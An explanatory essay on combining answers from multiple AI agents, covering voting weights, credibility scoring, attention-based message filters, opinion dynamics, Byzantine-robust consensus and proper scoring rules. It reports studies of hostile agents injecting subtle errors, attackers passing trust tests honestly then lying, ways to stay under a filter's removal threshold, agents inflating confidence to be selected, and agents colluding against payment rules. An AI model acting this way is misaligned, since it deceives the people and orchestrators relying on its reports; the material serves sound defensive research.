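The 83.7% is an average over close and lopsided votes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that if two options were equally likely beforehand and one leads by *d* votes, the leading option is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ). With *p* at 0.7, a 5–0 vote is right 98.6% of the time, a 4–1 vote 92.7%, and a 3–2 vote only 70%. About 44% of votes among five such agents split 3–2, and the orchestrator learns no more from these than it would from a single agent. Only a unanimous vote would exceed the shop's threshold of 0.9375 for merging a patch unread.

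### When agents make the same mistakes

Now suppose that half the time all five agents repeat one agent's answer. The group is then right 0.5 × 83.7% + 0.5 × 70% of the time, or about 77%, which is slightly worse than three independent agents (78.4%). Even an unlimited number of agents would be right only 85% of the time, because half the time they would still all be repeating one agent's answer.

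A common way to measure the loss is the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only 2.5 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

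Preventing agents from communicating does not make their answers independent. The models in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gave trading signals separately and still agreed. Using different models helps somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But it also found more shared errors among accurate models, so replacing a mixed panel with stronger models may reduce diversity.

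A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single agent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Counting votes does not distinguish a widely shared error from a well-supported answer.

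The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate the risk that all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all 67 models in a pool were wrong, in which case no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, these failures were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the correlation between pairs implied. They almost disappeared when the same science questions were multiple-choice, perhaps partly because some models guessed correctly.

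One advantage of voting on open-ended questions is that wrong answers can differ from one another, which matters more than how rare they are. If ten agents each solve a problem 40% of the time and the wrong ones all give different numbers, the right answer will typically get four votes and every other answer one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the most popular answer can then be right even when most agents are wrong and their failures are correlated.

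### Giving better agents more weight

Equal votes are the best rule for independent agents of equal accuracy, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves. If accuracies differ, each vote between two options should have the weight

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits Nitzan and Paroush with the rule of weighting each agent's vote by the natural log of its odds of being right. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The 90% agent should therefore outvote two 70% agents, whose weights add up to 1.69, but not three, whose weights add up to 2.54. An agent that is right half the time gets zero weight. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, because its vote for one of two options is evidence for the other.

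The table shows how often different groups would be right, with ties broken at random.

| Group | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at 0.9, two at 0.7 | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| One agent at 0.9, three at 0.7 | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| One agent at 0.9, three at 0.7 that always agree | 70.0% | 70.0% if they count as three, 90.0% if they count as one |

In the last row, the three weaker agents might be copies of one model. An orchestrator that has every agent's exact accuracy but doesn't account for this dependence will always follow the copies and score 20 points lower than the best agent alone. Independence can matter more than the number of agents, so a developer should find out which agents share a model before adding up their votes.

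The weight also depends on the number of options. With *K* options and wrong answers spread evenly, it becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). For four options, an agent with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 3.30 and one with accuracy 0.7 gets 1.95, so two weaker agents that agree should now outvote the stronger one, because two independent agents are unlikely to pick the same wrong answer out of three by chance. If one wrong option is especially tempting, as in the Colombian law questions, the extra weight is unjustified.

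### Credibility scores learned from results

To use these weights, a system needs an estimate of each agent's accuracy, such as one based on its past record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, instead update a score for each agent while the team works. Every agent starts at, say, 0.5. After each question, a judge rates the team's final answer from −1 to 1, and the system estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

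new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.2, an agent that starts at 0.5 and has a contribution of 0.6 rises to 0.56 after a perfect answer or falls to 0.44 after a thoroughly bad one.

If the agents work separately, the system can calculate each agent's contribution as its Shapley value, the average change in the reward when its answer is added, taken over all the possible groups it could join. If the agents talk to each other, removing one would change what the rest say, so a language model estimates the contributions from the conversation. The system then either gives the scores and the answers to a coordinating model, or converts the answers to numerical form, uses the scores to compute a weighted average, and picks the agent's answer closest to that average.

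The method can work even when most agents are hostile because its evidence comes from outside the group. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tested teams of two honest agents and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. Adding scores to the same coordinator raised accuracy in all but one of the reported comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 agents that communicated over random links, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose 10.5 points to 75.5%. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed around 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

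Plain majority voting did better on the school mathematics problems, even with three hostile agents out of five. Some of the hostile agents switched to the right answer during the conversation, which helped the vote, and errors in estimating contributions sometimes gave hostile agents too much credibility. The hostile agents were small models playing a role, so a more determined attacker might not switch so easily.

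The judge is the main weakness. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B cut the Qwen team's accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini judged code poorly. On 50 programming tasks, a single agent solved 32% before any discussion, while teams with credibility scores solved 16% or 12%, depending on who could talk to whom. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might be better used to answer the questions directly. The method therefore makes most sense where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as when software can run a test that no agent can change.

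Under this formula, a hostile agent that the others ignore also keeps its score however bad its answers are, because its contribution is near zero. It could save its influence for an important question.

### Reading trust from attention

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) judge the message instead of waiting for a result. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words), and components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token has in the next step. He, Dai and colleagues noticed that untrustworthy messages drew more attention than harmless ones and that different faults activated different heads.

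Their method, A-Trust, passes each message and its context through a model, by default Llama 3.1 8B. For each numbered attention head, it averages the attention to the message across the model's 32 layers, which gives 32 numbers. Six small statistical classifiers turn these into the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each bad message had only one of these faults.

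The system blocks a message if any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold. It sends factual claims that fall in an uncertain range to another model that has web search. It also records each agent's flagged messages, and one version removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions have been flagged. The classifiers stay fixed, so only this record changes with experience.

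In tests with four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages, while asking a language model to rate the messages caught 50–68%. This suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about bad messages that is missing from its stated ratings. In one attack, an intruder rewrote messages on their way between four fully connected agents. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on physics questions. A-Trust reduced this to 23.5%, or to 1.4% when the system also removed agents.

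Blocking harmless messages can increase errors. A-Trust flagged 7–10% of messages in attack-free runs that ended in a right answer, and error rates without an attack rose by 0.8 to 4.1 points. When attacks are rarer, harmless messages make up a larger share of those blocked. Suppose one message in 20 is malicious, and the filter blocks 85% of those and 8% of the rest. Only about 36% of the blocked messages would be malicious.

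In the tests, the removal rule detected every attacker and no honest agents, but these attackers misbehaved persistently. If the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, an agent would have to send malicious messages about 94% of the time before its average flag rate reached 80%. An agent that lied in half its messages would probably never be removed. A-Trust could also miss a clear, relevant and consistent lie about something a web search can't settle, such as whether a private test run passed.

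### How opinions move in a discussion

Voting treats each agent's answer as fixed. In a discussion, agents hear one another and revise, so one agent's mistake can become everyone's. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups. An agent's belief in the next round is

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)].

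Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's initial belief, and γᵢ is how firmly it holds that belief. The remaining weight, 1 − γᵢ, is its openness to revision. A share αᵢ of this weight goes to the agent's own current belief, and the rest goes to its neighbours' beliefs, each weighted by *w*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose an honest agent starts with a belief of 1 in the right answer and listens to a source that always reports 0 and never offers a new argument. The agent divides its attention equally between its own current belief and the source. If its openness is 0.8, its belief after one round is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The next values are 0.44 and 0.38, and it settles at 0.33. If its openness is 0.4, it settles at 0.75. If its openness is 1, its belief halves every round and approaches 0.

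In larger groups too, if all the other agents are fully open, one agent that never changes its mind will eventually win over every agent connected to it, directly or through others. A poor reputation doesn't prevent this, because giving the agent a low weight only slows the process.

Abedini and colleagues tested the formula on six language models, which discussed commonsense questions and the choice of software tools for ten rounds. The agents reported a probability for each option without using the formula to calculate it. The formula accounted for 85–98% of the variation in their beliefs when fitted to all ten rounds, and for 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds when fitted only to the first seven. Predicting the last three rounds is a fairly easy test because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, but the results show that simple averaging describes these conversations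 well. They also suggest that how often an agent hears a claim, and from whom, can matter more than the quality of the argument.

The layout of the network determines how far a stubborn attacker can spread its answer. In a star, all messages pass through a central agent, the hub. The table applies the paper's formulas to six agents who divide their attention as in the example above, with equal weight on each neighbour. The predicted share is the attacker's contribution to the group's average final opinion, which includes the attacker's own opinion. The last column gives the measured proportion of honest agents who abandoned a right answer, averaged over all models and conditions.

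| Attacker's position | Predicted share, openness 0.8 | Predicted share, openness 0.4 | Right answers lost in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 72% | 38% | 65% |
| Fully connected network | 40% | 22% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 18% | 24% |

The predicted and measured figures are different quantities, so only their order can be compared, and it matches. As honest agents are added, the share of an attacker at the edge or in a fully connected network approaches zero. If the other agents have an openness of 0.8, an attacker at the hub keeps a predicted share of at least 67% however many honest agents are added, because the other agents hear only the attacker.

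### Defences and a patient attacker

Based on the model, a system could defend itself by adding honest agents, making them less open, or reducing the weight they give the attacker. Running more agents costs more, and less open agents also resist good corrections, much as in Hussain and Nielbo's conformity experiments. Abedini and colleagues therefore focused on the weights.

In one version of their defence, the system's owner first gives every agent ten questions with known answers. An agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so one that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. The owner attaches these weights to the agents' messages and tells the recipients to follow the answer with the most trusted support. A second version also updates the weights using a random 20% of later questions. The table shows the proportion of right answers lost to an attacker.

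| Model | No defence | Initial test only | Initial test only, attacker passes it honestly | Test and later updates, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The initial test worked well against an attacker that always gave wrong answers. But an attacker that answered the test questions correctly and lied afterwards did far more damage than it could have with no defence, because the other agents had instructions to follow whoever scored best. Later updates repaired much of this damage, but three of the five models still lost more right answers than they had without a defence. This was a worst case, because the attacker knew when the test took place. An owner can make that less likely by mixing the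 test questions into ordinary work.

### Filtering out faulty agents without a referee

Abedini and colleagues rely on an owner with an answer key. Peers in an open network may have neither. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s as the problem of Byzantine agents, which may fail in any way, including by telling different neighbours different things. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt a classical solution to language models. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question, scores its own answer from 0 to 1, and then repeats these steps:

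1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself, ignoring any confidence the neighbour reports.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest.
4. It revises its answer in the light of the rest, or keeps it if none is better, and scores the result.

*F* is the largest number of faulty neighbours that the designers expect any reliable agent to have. Discarding *F* messages can cut off part of a thinly connected network, so the network has to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Even after discarding *F* messages, that agent hears from at least one outsider, so the network can't split into isolated groups.

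Seven fully connected agents can tolerate *F* = 3. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the group. A network can fail the condition even when every agent has several neighbours. Suppose two teams of four are fully connected internally and joined by one link. Every agent has at least three neighbours, but no agent has more than one in the other team. If the agent at one end of the link discards the message it receives over it, its team receives nothing from the other. A star, the usual layout with an orchestrator in the middle, cannot meet the condition for even one faulty agent, because each outer agent has only one neighbour.

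Lee and colleagues compared their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, with an earlier one that relied on self-reported confidence, which a dishonest agent can inflate. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents each scored 100% before communicating with three hostile agents. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93% with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with the earlier method. The new method prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but agents this strong would have done better without communicating.

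Weaker agents gained more than stronger ones in a test on 500 mathematics problems. The team had four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one hostile one, using small Qwen models. In one of the layouts tested, both Self-Anchored Consensus and the earlier method raised the weaker agents from 43% to 60%. The stronger agents rose from 68% to 71% with Self-Anchored Consensus but fell from 69% to 55% with the earlier method. Six rounds with seven agents take 91 model calls, while a simple vote takes seven.

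The robustness condition guarantees that information keeps flowing but doesn't guarantee that it is true. A confidently wrong agent may give its neighbours' right answers low scores and discard them, and agents that share a misconception may all approve the same false answer. The hostile agents in these tests only replayed a weak model's answers with full confidence. An agent that wrote persuasive false proofs would be a harder test of the scoring. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes having several evaluators score each answer and combining their scores with a geometric median, which a few extreme values can't shift far. This protects against dishonest evaluators only if most evaluators are honest.

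### What a central check can and cannot contain

Most working systems divide a job among agents instead of asking them all the same question, so an error in one part can spoil the whole result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if nobody checks the parts, a job split among *n* agents is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. It also shows that a central agent lowers this risk by catching errors.

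*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, measured such effects in working agents. It first analysed 180 configurations on four benchmarks and later expanded to 260 on six, which covered web research, finance, planning, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The study gave single agents and teams the same budget and tools and compared four team layouts. "Independent" agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. "Centralised" agents reported to an orchestrator, "decentralised" agents debated as peers, and "hybrid" teams did both.

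| Layout | Error amplification in the work record | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are not ratios of failure rates, since a single agent already fails 53% of the time and independent teams could not fail 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues measured amplification by failed tasks, it was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The text-based measure also had no significant effect of its own on success once they accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. The independent teams never voted, so the result is not evidence against majority voting.

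The kind of task mattered much more than these averages suggest. In financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources in parallel, a central orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, it lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%, and agents used much of their budget on messages about jobs that one agent could finish in a few steps. The most reliable pattern in the study was that adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time.

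Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator limits the spread of other agents' errors, whereas Abedini and colleagues found that an attacker does the most damage at the centre of a star network. Both findings follow from a layout in which the hub can check everything that passes through it, but no other agent can check the hub. In the shop, the orchestrator can stop a bad patch from the coding agent, but if it misreads the tax rule, both subagents will work from the mistake. If the reviewing agent received the developer's original request as well as the orchestrator's summary, it could notice the mistake.

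## Rewarding honest confidence when results can be checked

An orchestrator that can't check every patch can ask each coding agent how confident it is and use the patches with the highest reported confidence. An agent that gains from being chosen then has a reason to exaggerate. But if someone later finds out which patches worked, the system can reward agents for stating their confidence honestly.

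### What can serve as an incentive

A developer can build an incentive into training. A program scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Because the weights have changed, the effect remains after the scoring stops. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies this method to confidence by rewarding a model both for correct answers and for how well its stated confidence matches the results.

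A developer can also state a payoff in the prompt, for example by telling an agent that it earns a point for every correct answer. This doesn't change the agent's weights, so it can affect only how the agent behaves in that task. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional money on their answers. Betting did not significantly improve accuracy, but the size of a bet helped indicate how reliable the answer was. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while answers with tiny bets were much less reliable.

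Influence and further work are incentives for an agent only if they serve a goal it has, such as an operator's instruction to win as many jobs as possible. They don't change the model directly. But if developers keep the agents that win work and drop the rest, or train new models on the winners' output, exaggeration can spread without any agent aiming for it.

### Scores that reward sincerity

Suppose an agent believes that its patch is right with probability *q* and reports *r*. (These letters had other meanings in earlier sections.) The Brier score, in the version used here, is

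*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it doesn't. Take an agent with a belief of 0.7. If it reports 0.7, it scores 0.91 when the patch works and 0.51 when it fails, an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it reports 0.9, it scores 0.99 or 0.19, an average of 0.75. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.75. In general, the expected score is

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)².

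Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the agent's expected score unless *r* equals *q*. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the agent's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were 1 minus the distance between report and outcome, without squaring, an agent whose real belief is 0.7 would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

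A proper score rewards honest forecasts, but not necessarily good work. When a model in training chooses its answer as well as its confidence, it can score a perfect 1 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Its best guess, reported honestly at 70%, would score only 0.79 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows models gaming confidence rewards on practical datasets. *Beyond Binary Rewards* addresses this by adding a reward for correct answers. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the expected total for an honestly reported confidence *q* is 1 + *q*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right by its own estimate.

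The score may also give an agent too little reason to investigate. An agent that knows nothing about a patch and honestly reports 0.5 gets 0.75. If running the tests would make it certain, it would get 1, so running them is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.25. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate when payments are capped. With two possible outcomes, the best rule can pay the same for every report on one side of the agent's starting estimate. For an agent that starts at 0.5 and doesn't mind risk, that is a simple bet on whether the patch works. With the bet, becoming certain gains the agent 0.5 instead of 0.25, but the bet reveals only which side of 0.5 the agent's belief is on.

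### How selection undoes the score

Suppose three coding agents have each fixed a different bug, and today's release has room for two of the fixes. Agents A, B and C believe their fixes work with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The orchestrator selects the two fixes with the highest reported probabilities. Each agent receives the Brier score for its report, and being selected is worth another 0.04 to it.

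If all three are honest, C is left out. If C reports 0.61 instead, it takes B's place. Its expected score falls by 0.11², or 0.0121, and it gains 0.04, so the lie pays. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general condition. If selection is worth *b* and the score has weight η, raising a report by *d* to cross the cutoff pays whenever

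*b* > η*d*².

With *b* at 0.04 and η at 1, an agent gains from overstating its confidence by less than 0.2 if that is enough to cross the cutoff. It receives the whole benefit on crossing, while the penalty starts from zero and grows with the square of the overstatement. Giving the score more weight deters more agents, but no finite weight deters them all. To deter an agent that is 0.1 below the cutoff, η must be at least 4, and for one that is 0.01 below, at least 400, and some agents may be closer still.

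Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes the same conflict with a human forecaster. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. She consults a forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. A proper score would make the forecast honest if the forecaster cared only about the score, but this one also cares where the ceremony takes place.

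Experiments suggest that language models exaggerate their confidence when they are paid for being chosen. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) put a model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it fails. No scoring rule penalised exaggeration, so the only deterrent was the risk of losing the user's trust in the next round. Although the model was given its true chance of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. With real mathematics questions, it had to estimate its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when it was asked directly and by 0.192 in the game.

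An orchestrator could subtract a constant exaggeration, but the game also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The difference between the model's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones fell from 0.285 to 0.139 in the game. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the reports measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, because the reports have lost some of the information about which answers are right.

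### Raising the bar or cancelling the benefit

If agents need only pass a fixed threshold and don't compete for places, the orchestrator can allow for exaggeration by raising the threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that, with the Brier score, the threshold should be √(*b*/η) above the probability at which approval becomes worthwhile to the orchestrator. In the paper's example, that probability is 0.4, approval is worth *b* = 0.09 to the agent, and η = 1, so the threshold rises to 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. An agent whose real chance is 0.4 would lose 0.09 by claiming 0.7, which is exactly what approval is worth to it. Agents with a lower chance would lose more than that, so they report honestly and fail. Agents with a higher chance gain by claiming at least 0.7, so they pass.

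This sorts the agents correctly without any extra payment, but the reports stay inflated. Every agent with a real chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, so the reports are useless for other purposes, such as weighting votes by accuracy. It may also be impossible to raise the bar far enough. The shop merges a patch unread only above 0.9375, so if approval is worth 0.04, the bar would have to be about 1.14, which no report can reach. The score would need a weight of more than 10 to bring the bar below 1.

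Boutilier's solution cancels the agent's interest in the decision. The orchestrator works out what each agent gains from the choice its report leads to, deducts that amount, and adds a proper score. In the release example, it would deduct the 0.04 that A and B each gain from selection. C would then lose 0.0121 by exaggerating and gain nothing. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring. An agent always does best by reporting its true belief, as long as the orchestrator knows exactly what selection is worth to that agent.

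### Adding a charge for displacing others

The Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which Zhou and colleagues propose, also makes each agent bear the cost of taking a place from a better candidate. On top of the benefit *G* that it gets from selection, an agent receives the payment

−*G* − *charge* + (*z*/ε)(*xy* + η*S*).

The first term cancels the benefit, as in compensated scoring. The charge is the value that the other agents lose because this agent took part, calculated from their reports. Without A, the orchestrator would have selected B and C, whose reports add up to 1.1. With A, it selects only B from that pair, and B's report is 0.6, so A pays the difference of 0.5. B also pays 0.5, and C pays nothing. Economists call this a pivot charge, and the second price in a Vickrey auction is a special case of it.

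The rest of the payment depends on an audit, a check of whether the fix works. The orchestrator audits each fix with a fixed probability ε, and *z* is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. An audited agent receives its score and, if its fix was selected and works, the value *x* of its place, which is 1 here. The orchestrator divides these payments by ε to make up for the rounds without an audit. If it audits 30% of fixes, it multiplies the payments by about 3.3, so their average stays the same.

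The lottery must not depend on the reports, and it must include fixes the orchestrator left out. Otherwise an agent could influence whether anyone discovers its failures. Arghal and colleagues point out that when users see results only after delegating, an agent that expects to fail can hide the evidence by getting itself rejected.

An agent's only best report is its real belief, whatever the others report. Averaged over the audit and the outcome, its payoff is the total value of the selected fixes plus its score, apart from a term it can't influence. The total counts the agent's own fix at its real belief and the others at their reports. The orchestrator chooses the selection with the highest total according to all the reports, so if the agent reports its real belief, the orchestrator maximises the same total that the agent receives. A false report can't improve the selection for the agent,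 and it always lowers the agent's expected score, by at least η*d*² if the report differs from the real belief by *d*.

In the release example, C does worse by exaggerating because it receives 0.5 on average for the value of its fix but pays 0.6 for displacing B. The table shows C's total expected payoff for η = 1.

| Rule | C reports 0.50 | C reports 0.61 | Effect of exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
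| Score, with the benefit of selection left in | 0.750 | 0.778 | +0.028 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.750 | 0.738 | −0.012 |
| Full mechanism | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.112 |

Without the score, the charge would still produce the right selection, but it would not give agents a reason to report their exact beliefs. B could report anything above C's 0.5 and receive the same payoff. In one case that Zhou and colleagues examined, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported any value from 0.01 to 0.36 without reducing its payoff.

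### What language models reported

Zhou and colleagues tested models on 200 web searches. For each search, six agents proposed material and the system selected two. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each ran two of the agents. The researchers fixed each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked the same model for its final confidence under different payoffs. They also asked once with no payoff, to measure how much reports change just from asking again.

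| Payoff in the prompt | Change in confidence compared with asking again | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection only | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit of selection and Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Eligible agents are those whose initial confidence was too low for selection. The score removed about two thirds of the inflation, but half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff, as we would expect from the cutoff argument.

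The researchers then gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of every allowed report without marking the highest. The agents still chose what to report.

| Rule, with calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with initial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, with the benefit of selection left in | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
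| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

When the benefit of selection was left in, the calculator made the problem worse: 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff with it, compared with 51.6% without it. Agents that can calculate their payoffs more accurately are better at exploiting a flawed rule.

Compensated scoring reproduced the honest selection 7 percentage points more often than the full mechanism. Its agents also picked the highest-paying report more often (93.7% versus 86.7% of the time). The full mechanism had fewer crossings and slightly more accurate reports, with an average squared error of 0.403 versus 0.412. The models always had the calculator under both rules, so the results don't show whether they would be honest if they had to work out the payoffs themselves.

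The case for the extra charge is that it makes mistakes less harmful. In the release example, lying lowers C's payoff by about nine times as much under the full mechanism. Across the web searches, the average payoff from honesty exceeded that of the best report that would have changed the selection by 0.335 under compensated scoring and 0.646 under the full mechanism. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect with software that added random errors to the payoffs, then picked the report with the highest resulting payoff. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the full mechanism.

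To match this, compensated scoring would have to weight the score about eight times as heavily, which would multiply the variance of its audited payments by 64. Compensated scoring is the simpler choice for agents that calculate well, but the charge is more useful when their calculations are rough.

With exact calculation, the two rules do equally well. In a second test, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database failures, and the system passed on two of their diagnoses for each failure. The selected diagnoses had a success rate of 62.7% with a score that left the benefit in and 90.7% with the full mechanism. Compensated scoring also led to the same selection as honest reporting every time. Software chose each agent's best report, so the test confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but not that language models would behave this way.

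### When the benefit is wrong or agents can pay each other

The orchestrator can cancel the value each agent gets from being selected only if it knows that value. When the figure was exact, software that always chose the best report reproduced the honest selection 100% of the time. With a 5% error, it did so only 46.5% of the time under the full mechanism and about 15% under compensated scoring.

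The difference comes from what an agent loses by crossing the cutoff. Selection was worth 1 in these tests, so underestimating its value by 5% left 0.05 of the benefit uncancelled. Under compensated scoring, that is enough to offset the scoring loss from raising a report by up to √0.05, or about 0.22. Under the full mechanism, an agent that displaces a candidate 0.05 better than itself also loses 0.05 through the charge, if each place is worth 1. It therefore gains only when it is within slightly less than 0.05 of the cutoff. Neither rule prevents manipulation by agents that are close enough to the cutoff.

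A developer who runs the whole system may set the benefit of being selected, for example as points in the prompt, and can then avoid the problem by giving no points for selection. In an open market, an agent's operator may earn fees or win customers that the orchestrator never observes. Zhou and colleagues exclude such outside benefits from their proof. Boutilier shows that a decision-maker who knows the expert's interests only approximately can't guarantee honesty, but can limit how far the forecast departs from what the expert believes. The limit is tighter if the payment rule penalizes errors more heavily near the point where the decision changes, so the payments need not be large everywhere.

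The proof also assumes that agents can't pay one another. In the release example, A and B each pay a charge equal to C's report. If C lowers its report from 0.5 to 0.4, it loses 0.01 in score and saves A and B 0.1 each. C would have no reason to do this alone, but the three together gain 0.19 and could share it. A company that ran all three agents would gain the same amount without any payments between them.

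The proof also does not cover later rounds. If looking confident now would win an agent more work later, the orchestrator would have to estimate and cancel that benefit too.

### Whether agents maximise the stated payoff

These rules won't produce honest reports from an agent that ignores its payoff. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. When the penalty is 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models almost never declined, and their stated confidence barely changed with the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average result, scaled to the size of the penalty, was −0.54. It would have been −0.09 if software had used the model's stated confidence to decide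 when to answer.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose models responded strongly to a payoff in the prompt. The difference may be partly due to the payoffs rewarding different behavior. A model can exaggerate just by giving a higher number, but to decline a question it has to go against its habit of always answering. If so, an incentive in a prompt will work best when it rewards what a model already tends to do, and a rule that rewards restraint will need software to enforce it.

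Models also differ in whether they find the honest strategy when it is the best one. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran an auction in which a bidder's best strategy is to bid its true value. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 runs, while the older Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, though its bids were usually close. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examined 21,990 bidding plans from four model families and found that many departures from the best bid already appeared in the written plan, which suggests that the models misunderstood the strategy rather than just writing down the wrong number.

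Lying doesn't always benefit the agent either. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents submitted ranked lists of partners to a program that paired them up. They gained by misreporting their preferences under one rule that agents can manipulate, but under another, misreporting often left them with worse partners. An orchestrator can't assume that a model will be honest just because honesty is in its interest, or that a model that lies has a clever plan.

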